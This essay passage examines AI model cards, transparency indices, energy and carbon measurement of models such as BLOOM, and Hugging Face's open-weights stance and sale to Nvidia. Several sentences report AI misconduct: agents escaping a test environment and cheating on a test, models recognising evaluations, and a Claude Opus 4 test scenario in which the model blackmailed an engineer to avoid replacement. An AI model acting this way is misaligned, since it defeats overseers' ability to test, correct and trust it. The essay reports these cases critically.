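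Cards for popular models are probably fuller now. When Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, all but two had a card and 75.2 per cent had some safety information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These studies used different samples and definitions from Liang's, so the figures do not measure a trend. Cards for less popular models still have large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found that information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was sparse or missing.

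A section of a model card can also be too vague to be useful. Chae and colleagues criticize statements such as "may generate harmful content", which do not tell the reader what the developer tested or when the model failed. Among their 500 models, 256 had documentation with terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 183 had terms related to bias. Terms for catastrophic risks were therefore more common than terms for bias, the harm that Mitchell designed cards to expose, although a keyword count cannot show whether anyone ran a test.

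A card also does not bind the person who downloads the model. Only 21.2 per cent of the 500 cards mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and most of the models came with ordinary open-source licences, which grant such broad permission that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. BLOOM's Responsible AI License avoids this conflict by putting the restrictions in the licence itself. Even then, a developer has few ways to find out what people do with a copy on their own machines.

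### What the large companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

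Much of the fall may come from a harder test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several others stricter. But companies also became less open in some ways. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top scorers. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's official summary.

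IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, which suggests that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand documentation that users of a free chatbot never ask for. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

In 2023, the researchers scored Hugging Face for an open model, and it was one of four companies well above the average. The later results show that releasing a model's weights does not guarantee transparency. Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged only 30.

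No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, so readers cannot tell what a high score means without this information.

### Disclosure compared with alignment

Documentation gives other people the means to judge a model without changing it, while alignment research tries to change what the model does. In a common alignment method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it further to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who relied on documentation alone would publish the error rate for Black women of the face-recognition software in the table above and expect police forces to reject the product, whereas someone who wanted to change the software's behaviour would retrain it.

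The two approaches often work best together. The second sample card in Mitchell's paper was for a program that flags toxic comments. The program's first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The developers then corrected much of the bias. The card gives results for both versions, and without those measurements nobody could have known whether the correction had worked.

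In her 2023 remarks, Mitchell objected to general-purpose models "with values applied post-hoc", meaning that a company first builds a system for almost any task and then tries to correct its behaviour. She would start with people's needs and rights and build a model for a specific task. Her model cards suit such models because a developer can list the proper uses of, for example, a smile detector on half a page. Listing them all is impossible for a chatbot that millions of people consult on all sorts of subjects. The industry has nonetheless put most of its money into general models, which has made the card's central section, on proper uses, harder to write.

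People who fear extinction have a different reason to find documentation insufficient. Documentation works when somebody can read about a fault and refuse the product, or sue after the damage. If a model could cause a catastrophe, describing it accurately would not make it safe, and there might be no later version in which to fix the problem. But if a company doesn't disclose how it aligned a model, the public has only the company's assurance that the training worked. Chae and colleagues propose that cards should record the feedback and earlier models that shaped a model's refusals, so that outsiders can examine the alignment work too.

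### What a card cannot show

A card can only contain what its author tested and chose to report. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)" and also recommended outside audits. The limit on testing is harder to remove, because although the developers of a smile detector know roughly what it can do, general models often turn out to have abilities that nobody trained them for or thought to check. OpenAI, for instance, had not expected the agents that broke into Hugging Face to escape their test environment.

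To rely on any figure on a card, readers must also assume that the model behaves in use as it did under test. This is reasonable for software that cannot distinguish a test photograph from any other, but language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, describes the model remarking during some safety tests that it seemed to be under evaluation. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

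Leading laboratories now issue a *system card* with a new model, a report much longer than the original model card. The system cards of 2025 and 2026 descend from Mitchell's proposal and still cover matters such as bias, but they also address the concerns of alignment researchers, including whether the model deceives its users or could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is more than 100 pages long. It describes an invented scenario in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and often tried to blackmail one of them. By publishing this, Anthropic made the kind of disclosure Mitchell proposed, on a subject that people worried about extinction care about most.

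The company that builds a model usually still writes its card, and a long card can disclose little. Wan and colleagues found that companies often report many evaluations with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that only some let independent testers examine a model before release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers of the leading models rarely publish results on standard tests of responsible AI. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic and OpenAI were both in a middle group that averaged 36. OpenAI, Google and Amazon scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although the type of model is among the first items on Mitchell's two-page card.

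## Measuring the energy and carbon costs of AI models

Few model cards have a section on environmental impact. To write one, developers must first work out their model's electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions. Sasha Luccioni has spent years developing ways to do this. Her measurements quantify a harm that is happening now, which nobody can do for extinction.

The results are usually in tonnes of *carbon dioxide equivalent* (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases emitted. A tonne of methane, for example, counts as 25 tonnes of CO2e over a century.

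### BLOOM's footprint

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) counts the electricity used for training, the electricity that kept the rest of the computer system running, and the emissions from making the equipment.

Training took 118 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, or 1,082,990 chip-hours. The team did not have a continuous record of the power each chip drew, so they used its rated maximum of 400 watts (0.4 kilowatts), since the chips were running at close to full capacity:

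1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

They then multiplied this by the *carbon intensity* of the French grid, meaning the emissions from each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At 57 grams, it is low, because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power:

433,196 kWh × 57 g = 24.7 tonnes of CO2e

The figure of 25 tons in Luccioni's TED talk leaves out the network, the cooling and the power that servers draw when idle. To measure these, the team compared the electricity use of the Jean Zay supercomputer in different states. With the servers off, the supporting equipment drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109. Nearly half of the power was therefore used for things other than the training itself, and this overhead added 14.6 tonnes to the emissions estimate.

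Luccioni and colleagues estimated that making one server emits about 2,500 kilograms of CO2e and making one chip emits at least 150 kilograms. They spread these emissions over six years of use and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used, which came to 11.2 tonnes. Nvidia did not publish a figure for its chips, so the manufacturing estimate is the least certain part of the total.

The total was 50.5 tonnes, twice the number in the talk. It may be somewhat too high, because a chip's rated power already includes its idle power, so adding idle power separately probably counts some electricity twice. Using the measured 200 kilowatts over 118 days would give a total of about 44 tonnes. The researchers said they were more interested in the relative size of each part than in an exact number.

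Before the final training run, BigScience trained smaller models to settle on a design, and together these emitted more than the final run did. The whole project emitted about 124 tonnes, including emissions from idle power and hardware.

### The same run on a dirtier grid

BLOOM's carbon footprint depends heavily on the location of the computer that trained it. The table uses the study's figures for electricity (689,842 kWh, including idle power) and hardware manufacturing (11.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent), with only the electricity grid varied.

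| Grid | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Total for BLOOM, tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| France, where BLOOM's training took place | 57 | 51 |
| The grid used for OPT, a Meta model | 231 | 171 |
| The grid used for Gopher, a DeepMind model | 330 | 239 |
| United States average | 385 | 277 |
| The grid used for OpenAI's GPT-3 | 429 | 307 |

The same model would have had six times the carbon footprint on the grid that powered GPT-3's training. Training OPT used a quarter less electricity than training BLOOM but emitted nearly three times as much carbon. The figure for average US carbon intensity comes from *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on another Meta model. The paper applied that average to several models so that readers could compare them as if they had all been trained in the same data centre.

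BLOOM's emissions were therefore low mostly because of the French grid, not because of open science or an efficient design. Openness did let other people see the figures. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated the emissions of many models from outside and put BLOOM at 220 tonnes because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Anyone can correct that mistake because BigScience published the facts. The same study estimated about 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, roughly what a thousand Americans emit in a year. Other outside estimates are similar, but OpenAI has not published the records needed to check them.

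### The cost of each request

A company trains a model once but may run it billions of times. Running a trained model to answer a request is called *inference*. Luccioni and her co-authors ran BLOOM on a rented cloud server for 18 days, during which it handled 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Keeping the model loaded in memory, ready for the next request, used about three-quarters of the energy, so a model with few users consumes more energy per answer.

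Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024), in *Power Hungry Processing*, extended the measurements to 88 models and ten tasks. They gave each model 1,000 requests from each of three datasets, repeated every test ten times, and recorded the electricity with CodeCarbon. These are some of the averages:

| Task | kWh per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.002 |
| Classifying images | 0.007 |
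| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarising text | 0.049 |
| Writing captions for images | 0.063 |
| Generating images | 2.907 |

Generating an image took about 1,450 times as much energy as classifying a piece of text and over 400 times as much as classifying an image. A classifier only chooses among a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, whereas an image generator has to produce every pixel.

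A few very inefficient models raised the average for images, and the median was 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images. The least efficient model used 11.49 kWh per 1,000, or about half a smartphone charge for each image. An earlier version of the study used an official estimate of the energy in a phone charge that was too low. By that estimate, each image would have used almost a full charge. The text generators in the test wrote only ten tokens per request, while a chatbot's answer can run to hundreds, so the gap between images and ordinary chat is smaller than the one in the table.

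The researchers thought their most important result was that general-purpose models use more energy and emit more carbon than specialized ones. A small model trained only to judge the sentiment of a text emitted 0.32 grams of CO2e per 1,000 requests, compared with 4.67 grams for BLOOMz-7B, a smaller relative of BLOOM that can do many tasks. They saw no convincing evidence that well-defined services such as web search and navigation needed general models. But the general models were more accurate on average at classifying text.

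"Power Hungry Processing" estimates when a model's inference will have used as much energy as its training. Training and fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B took 59,257 kWh, and each request took about 0.0001 kWh, so inference matches that total after about 593 million requests. A service with 10 million requests a day would reach that number in two months. In a popular service, the choice of model for each request can therefore affect energy use more than how the developer trained the model.

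### The AI Energy Score

In February 2025 Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, then at Salesforce, turned this kind of test into a public rating and presented it at the Paris summit. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) compares the rating to the energy labels on household appliances. The first edition rated 166 models.

The AI Energy Score documentation describes a test in which a model answers 1,000 requests for one task, one at a time, on Nvidia's H100 chip. The organisers average the electricity used over ten runs and count only the chip's consumption, because central processors and memory vary between machines. For each task, they divide the range of results into five bands and give five stars to the models that use the least electricity. They rate text generators in three size classes, according to the hardware each needs, so a large five-star model can use more electricity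 than a one-star model that runs on a home computer. They recalculate the stars about every six months, and a model can lose a star because its competitors have improved.

Unlike refrigerators, which all keep food cold whatever their energy label, AI models differ in how well they do their job. The energy score does not measure the quality of a model's answers, and according to its documentation, users should check accuracy separately.

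This matters most for *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In December 2025 the project published results for 40 open models. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that models with reasoning switched on used 30 times as much energy on average as those without it. An earlier version, published by Bloomberg in 2025 under the same title, gave the figure as 100 times, so the results for individual models are a safer guide. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models went from 18 Wh to 9,462 Wh. The gap was much smaller for OpenAI's largest open model, which used 5,313 Wh at its low setting and 8,504 Wh at its high one.

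The prompts ranged from who won a particular Super Bowl to hard mathematics. Reasoning is mostly unnecessary for the football question but may be essential for getting the mathematics right. Luccioni concluded that users should choose "the right model for the right task".

Most of the best-known closed models have no energy score. Anyone can submit an open model by entering its name on a web page, but only the owner can test a closed one. The project wrote software that lets companies run the test on their own machines and send in the logs without revealing the model, so secrecy does not fully explain the missing scores. No law requires companies to take part, and a bad rating would be embarrassing. Google also runs Gemini on chips it designs itself, so a test on Nvidia hardware would be a poor measure of the model's energy use.

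One exception is Salesforce, which helped to develop the score and publishes energy figures for some of its own models, although these do narrow jobs such as matching customers' names. Outsiders can estimate a closed model's energy use from its rumoured size, but this is a poor substitute for a direct measurement. Mosharaf Chowdhury, whose group at the University of Michigan (2026) measures open models, said that people worried about AI's energy use can be too pessimistic and supporters of new data centres too optimistic, and that much remains unknown because companies do not share direct measurements.

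### What Google and Mistral disclosed

Two companies published their own figures in the summer of 2025. Google took its figures from meters in its data centres. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines, and overheads such as cooling. Elsworth and colleagues estimated the prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e and its water use at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops.

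The researchers at Google objected to the method behind the AI Energy Score. Large services process many requests together in a *batch*, which spreads the energy used to run the chip across them, whereas the score requires one request at a time. The score therefore probably overstates how much energy models consume in use. Two existing ways of measuring the same Llama model gave results that differed by a factor of six. The objection is a good reason not to use the score to estimate a company's total consumption, but it matters less for the ranking, because every model takes the test under the same conditions.

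Google's own number has several limits:

- It is a median. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. This describes a typical request well, but the total depends on the mean, which includes the few very expensive requests.
- The carbon figure gives Google credit for the clean electricity it buys. On that basis its electricity emitted 94 grams of CO2e per kWh in 2024, against 345 grams for the grids that its data centres actually draw on. Using the higher number would triple the footprint of a prompt, to about 0.09 grams.
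- It covers only text prompts to one app, and excludes training.
- The paper does not give the number of prompts, so nobody outside Google can calculate a total.

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) is a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2, a model made by the Paris company Mistral AI. Mistral worked on the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that two other consultancies had reviewed it. He thought it was more detailed than anything he had seen from another large laboratory. Mistral estimated that a typical reply of 400 tokens emits 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumes 45 millilitres of water.

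Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but the ratio does not measure the models' relative efficiency, because the two companies counted different things and Google's purchases of clean power lower its figure. According to The Decoder, Mistral admitted that its analysis was a rough estimate, partly because the industry has no agreed standard. Luccioni told BetaKit in 2026 that some large companies had become better at disclosure, but that without common rules their customers could not compare the results.

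OpenAI has disclosed less. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh. He did not explain what this included, but the figure is close to an independent estimate of 0.3 Wh by the research group Epoch AI. A widely cited estimate from 2023 was ten times higher.

### The rebound effect

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. This should have cut the company's electricity use, unless people responded by using more AI. Economists call that response the *rebound effect*, or Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making coal worth using for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the idea that economical use of fuel would reduce consumption: "The very contrary is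 the truth."

Total energy is the energy per request multiplied by the number of requests. If each request takes a tenth of the energy and people make five times as many, the total falls by half, so the rebound in demand cancels only part of the saving. If they make 20 times as many, the total doubles. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. Demand is elastic when people buy considerably more as the price falls. The paper argues that developers will use any gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. Switching on reasoning increases energy use 30-fold, which would cancel nearly all of a 33-fold efficiency gain even with no additional users.

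AI can also cause emissions indirectly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks that draws on work by Luccioni and Emma Strubell, describes how people can put the time or money they save with AI towards other consumption. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) gives the example of oil and gas companies, which can use digital technology to extract fuel more cheaply and so sell more of it. For this reason, Carbone 4 wants technology companies' disclosures to take account of their customers. Figures for energy per prompt do not include any of these emissions.

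*Expert Assessment* goes further and treats it as established that the industry reinvests its efficiency gains and that the net result is harmful. But rising consumption after an efficiency gain does not show that the gain caused the rise, since investors were putting large sums into AI anyway. Google's electricity use did grow between 2023 and 2024, and *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that the company expects AI to make its emissions harder to cut. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that efficiency alone will solve the problem, but not to determine how large the rebound is.

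### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used between 1 and 1.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2022, according to *Power Hungry Processing*, and AI accounted for only part of that. The AI Energy Score documentation puts AI's own consumption at 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about a third of one per cent of world electricity. Its worst case for 2035 is 1,370 TWh. BetaKit reports a Goldman Sachs projection that all data centres together will use 3 to 4 per cent of the world's electricity by the end of the decade. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a ChatGPT question can use up to ten times as much electricity as a Google search, although the newer figures for a prompt suggest that this is out of date.

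Forecasts for 2035 depend on how many chips companies buy and how efficient those chips become, so the highest number should not be read as a prediction. The trend is clearer in the United States, where data centres used 4.4 per cent of electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028, according to the documentation.

Data centres can be a heavy burden locally even if their share of global energy use is small. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Metz and Bass found that wholesale electricity prices near data centres had risen by as much as 267 per cent in five years. According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the United States is adding 46 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2030, largely to meet demand from data centres. Pollution from the new plants affects people living nearby, whether or not they use AI.

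An individual user's text prompts, by contrast, use very little energy. Someone who sends Gemini 50 median text prompts a day for a year uses about 4.4 kWh. On the average American grid, generating that electricity emits 1.7 kilograms of CO2e, about as much as driving a small petrol car 14 kilometres. Even a billion people doing this would use only 4.4 TWh, a small fraction of the estimate for AI as a whole. Telling people to send fewer messages is therefore a poor way to cut AI's emissions. Most of the electricity must go to other uses, such as training, images, video, long chains of reasoning and agents that work for hours, which companies disclose least about.

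### Comparing the climate cost with extinction risk

Even if Luccioni is right to rank climate change above every other problem, AI's contribution to it is not equally important, because AI is a small part of the cause. At the average American carbon intensity, generating 100 TWh of electricity would emit 38.5 million tonnes of CO2e, or about 0.1 per cent of what the world emits each year by burning fossil fuels.

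The measurements are a good reason to pay attention to AI's energy use, because they have revealed large differences between models that do similar work, and companies can act on those differences at little cost. But measuring energy use cannot settle whether it deserves more attention than extinction risk, since a measured harm can still be the smaller one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every 4,000 tonnes of CO2e eventually causes one death. AI's electricity use in 2025 would then cause nearly 10,000 deaths. If AI had a chance of about one in 800,000 each year of killing all eight billion people, the average yearly deaths would be the same. Anyone who makes the stronger claim and ranks the energy problem higher on these grounds must believe the chance is smaller than that. Luccioni's doubts about forecasting don't support such a confident estimate.

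She could reply that the calculation is rigged, because almost any invented probability, multiplied by eight billion, will outweigh a measured harm. That is a serious objection to ranking dangers this way, and it removes a reason for putting extinction first, but it doesn't show that energy should come first instead.

The better case for energy research is that it costs little and is known to work. Switching off reasoning in the small DeepSeek model cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent, and users can already do this for any question that doesn't need reasoning. Nobody can yet name a step that reduces the risk of extinction by a known amount. A government with a little money to spend could reasonably require companies to publish their energy use, even if it thought extinction was the greater danger.

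## The company's case for open weights

Luccioni could measure BLOOM because she had the model itself. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, defends open weights on much broader grounds. He thinks the main danger in AI is that a few companies will control it and develop it in secret, and that letting anyone download models is the best protection. Like him, the ethics researchers dislike extinction warnings, but for different reasons. Hugging Face does restrict some models that its users want to share.

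### What Delangue says about extinction

In a 2026 interview with Observer, Delangue said existential risk is worth studying but should not take over the conversation. He would rather people talked about bias, misinformation and the disruption of work. He blamed the fear of extinction on science fiction, which he thinks leads people to imagine human motives in software and then panic about them.

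Delangue went further in early November, at the WIRED World Fair in Miami. He put his *p(doom)*, the probability he assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). A Chinese report of the same event, IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO 称 AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车*, adds that he saw the main risk in a few companies building advanced models behind closed doors.

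Exame points out that this was a personal opinion, not a measurement. A very low estimate needs evidence as much as a high one does. Delangue's claim is also stronger than Luccioni's. She told her TED audience that nobody really knows what will happen in ten or twenty years, and if she is right, Delangue cannot know that the risk is close to zero.

The two reports also differ on what Delangue was estimating. Exame refers to an existential catastrophe and IT之家 to extinction. If a few companies gained power that nobody could ever take back, humanity would have lost control of its future, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. The most extreme form of Delangue's greatest worry is therefore an existential risk. He can still put the probability of extinction close to zero, but he should give existential catastrophe a higher number unless he thinks such power would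 always be temporary.

Delangue also sees some warnings as marketing. On the Equity podcast in 2026, he discussed the American government's scrutiny of Mythos, an Anthropic model. He said that being called "too dangerous" can be effective marketing for a leading laboratory, though he thought it fair for the government to seek more transparency. In another interview, he compared Mythos with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He recalled that people had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release when it was just autocomplete. He said that Mythos was now reaching more and more users and that he did not expect it to destroy the world.

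The GPT-2 case shows that experts can overestimate a danger, but one false alarm is weak evidence about a far more capable system. Anthropic also widened access to Mythos gradually, so the caution Delangue was criticising may be part of the reason there was no disaster.

### How open weights could help

A company that sells access to a closed model controls what outsiders can learn about it. They can send the model questions and read its answers, but the company can change it without telling them. Researchers who have a model's weights can repeat a test on the same model as often as they like, study the calculations inside the network and publish results that others can check. Delangue told Observer that releasing the weights is more responsible because it lets everyone examine the technology instead of trusting a handful of laboratories. But outsiders cannot examine the training data unless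 the developer publishes that too.

Delangue also expects open models to limit the power of the largest laboratories. He says he has repeatedly seen companies start with a closed model and later switch to an open one to save money, and a supplier has less power over customers who can leave. But open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than its production, because downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train the next one. Delangue's own examples of successful open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, come from Chinese companies with large computing budgets. If those companies stopped publishing, users would keep their old copies and gradually fall behind.

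Delangue said the July attack on Hugging Face made it more important to support open models. Exame reports that the OpenAI model mainly responsible was a research model unavailable to the public. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Hugging Face used Nvidia's version of an open Chinese model to help it respond. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that openness gives defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because potentially many more people are protecting systems than attacking them.

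The attack supports Delangue's complaint about secret development but doesn't fit his explanation of why people fear AI. About 700 agents joined in an attempt to cheat on a test, and people can find that alarming without imagining human motives in the software. One incident is not enough to show whether open weights make a catastrophe more or less likely.

### How his argument differs from the ethics researchers'

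Mitchell and her co-authors also complained about concentrated power in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. But the ethics researchers focus on what developers owe the people AI harms, such as reporting error rates separately for each group or giving people a say in how companies use their work. Delangue is concerned with who has the technology, and he wants to give it to more people. If a face-recognition program often misidentifies Black women, it will do so whether one company owns it or a million people have copies. Wider access would help only if somebody used it to find the fault and somebody else fixed it.

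They also differ on regulation. Luccioni has called for laws on where and when companies may use language models. Delangue accepts more scrutiny of the largest laboratories but warns against extending the rules to start-ups and universities, which have far less money to comply with them. His concern about cost is reasonable, but a small company can also sell a biased hiring program, which harms the people it rejects regardless of the company's size.

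Delangue is more optimistic about jobs than many critics of the industry. He told Observer that the fear of mass unemployment is "largely overblown" because AI replaces tasks, not whole jobs. He predicted that 100 million people would be building AI by 2028 and suggested that the public would resent the technology less if more people helped make it. That may be true of people who learn to build AI, but it offers little to an artist whose work a company has already taken.

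### The limits on openness

In practice, Hugging Face treats openness as a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which Irene Solaiman published in 2023 while at Hugging Face, describes six ways to release a model. Solaiman had previously worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI.

| Type of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing beyond what the developer reports | Gopher |
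| Staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use of the model through the developer's own service | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own software can use the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, with the training data and code open to inspection | BLOOM |

Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can examine more of the model, and the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman did not recommend one option for every model. Her scale makes Delangue's contrast between open and closed development look too simple. For example, OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 while it watched for misuse, so the model Delangue cites as a false alarm eventually became open.

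Even BLOOM's licence forbids people to use the model for medical advice, to impersonate others without their consent or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who adapts the model must pass these restrictions on. Many open-source programmers would not call this an open-source licence, because the usual definition doesn't allow limits on what people use the software for.

Developers on Hugging Face can also use the gating that Mitchell has worked on, and can approve each download request by hand. This discourages casual misuse and gives the developer some record of who has the model. But someone can lie when registering, and an approved user can pass on a copy.

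Hugging Face sometimes goes further and blocks a model altogether. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, trained a language model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. He called it GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board. Delangue at first said the model could stay on Hugging Face, partly because its model card warned of the problems, although the company had switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. The company later blocked downloads too. Although it promotes model cards, it did not accept this model on the strength of its documentation. The block did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

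### Sexual deepfakes

Openness conflicts most directly with the ethics team's concerns when it makes a present harm easier to commit. One example is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or having sex. Anyone with an open image generator can train a small add-on file on a few photographs of a woman, and the generator will then produce new pictures of her. Most of the work is in training the original generator, and somebody else has already done that and given the generator away.

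A company that runs a closed image service can refuse requests for sexual images and ban users who keep trying. If its filter fails, it can fix the filter for everyone at once. A company has no such control over a model that runs on somebody else's computer. When Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came out in 2022, its code included a filter for sexual images, but users could remove it with a small change.

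Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, but the add-on files are harder to police. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models made to reproduce the likenesses of real people. Users had copied them from Civitai, a rival site, after it banned such models. These files contain no images and can be used to make harmless pictures as well as sexual ones, so a moderator cannot tell from a file alone how people will use it. Hugging Face could ban every model of a real person uploaded without their consent. This would also remove some satire and harmless fan art, but the ethics researchers' own emphasis on consent strongly supports doing so.

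Delangue's argument does not adequately address this problem. Inspection can reveal what the file does, but competition does not protect the woman in the pictures, and she has no practical defence once copies have spread. The benefits of open weights may still outweigh this harm, but the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit.

### The company's commercial interest

Hugging Face profits when people share models, just as OpenAI profits when people pay to use closed ones. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by July 2026, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. A law that restricted downloads of powerful models would probably shrink Hugging Face's business.

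Delangue's point about marketing therefore applies to him too, since an estimate of "close to zero" can help protect a company that distributes open models, just as "too dangerous" can help sell a closed one. He gave the estimate two months after Hugging Face agreed to the sale to Nvidia, which would make him a billionaire. His financial interest does not make the estimate wrong, but he has offered little support for it beyond earlier false alarms.

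In his favour, he backed open models well before they were an obvious commercial success. He admitted to Observer that his prediction about their importance had been "maybe a little bit too ambitious and too early", and that closed models had dominated the headlines for years.

### The sale to Nvidia

Delangue has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", as Lilly (2026) recalled in *It's Official* on the day Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face. In late 2025 he turned down $500 million from Nvidia, which would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion and given Nvidia only part of it. In the summer of 2026 he himself approached Huang, and on 3 September Nvidia said it would buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that about $11.9 billion of this would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about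 $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia.

Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face now needed more resources, scale and visibility, and that Nvidia was a "perfect home". Yet Observer had reported earlier in the year that the company was funding its growth from revenue, and Delangue had refused an earlier offer from Nvidia because he did not want a dominant investor. He could argue that the closed laboratories have become so rich that an open platform needs a rich owner to compete, but this would mean accepting one concentration of power to resist another.

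In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that users could choose their own cloud provider. He also promised that it would continue to support chips from different makers and that users would not have to use Nvidia's. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep the promise about models, because people who download a model need chips to run it and Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. It has much less reason to treat its rivals' chips equally. It could keep its promises about chips and still favour its own, for example by making new models work on them first.

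*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. A buyer willing to pay that much probably cares more about the company's position in the industry than about its current income.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV and based on two unnamed sources. The questions came during an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have also examined Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That deal worried specialists who depend on the software, and Nvidia promised them continued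 access. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

Huang then resigned on 12 November, during a board inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* reports that the board has said it does not plan to bring him back. Delangue called it a "really sad day" and promised to keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Mint.

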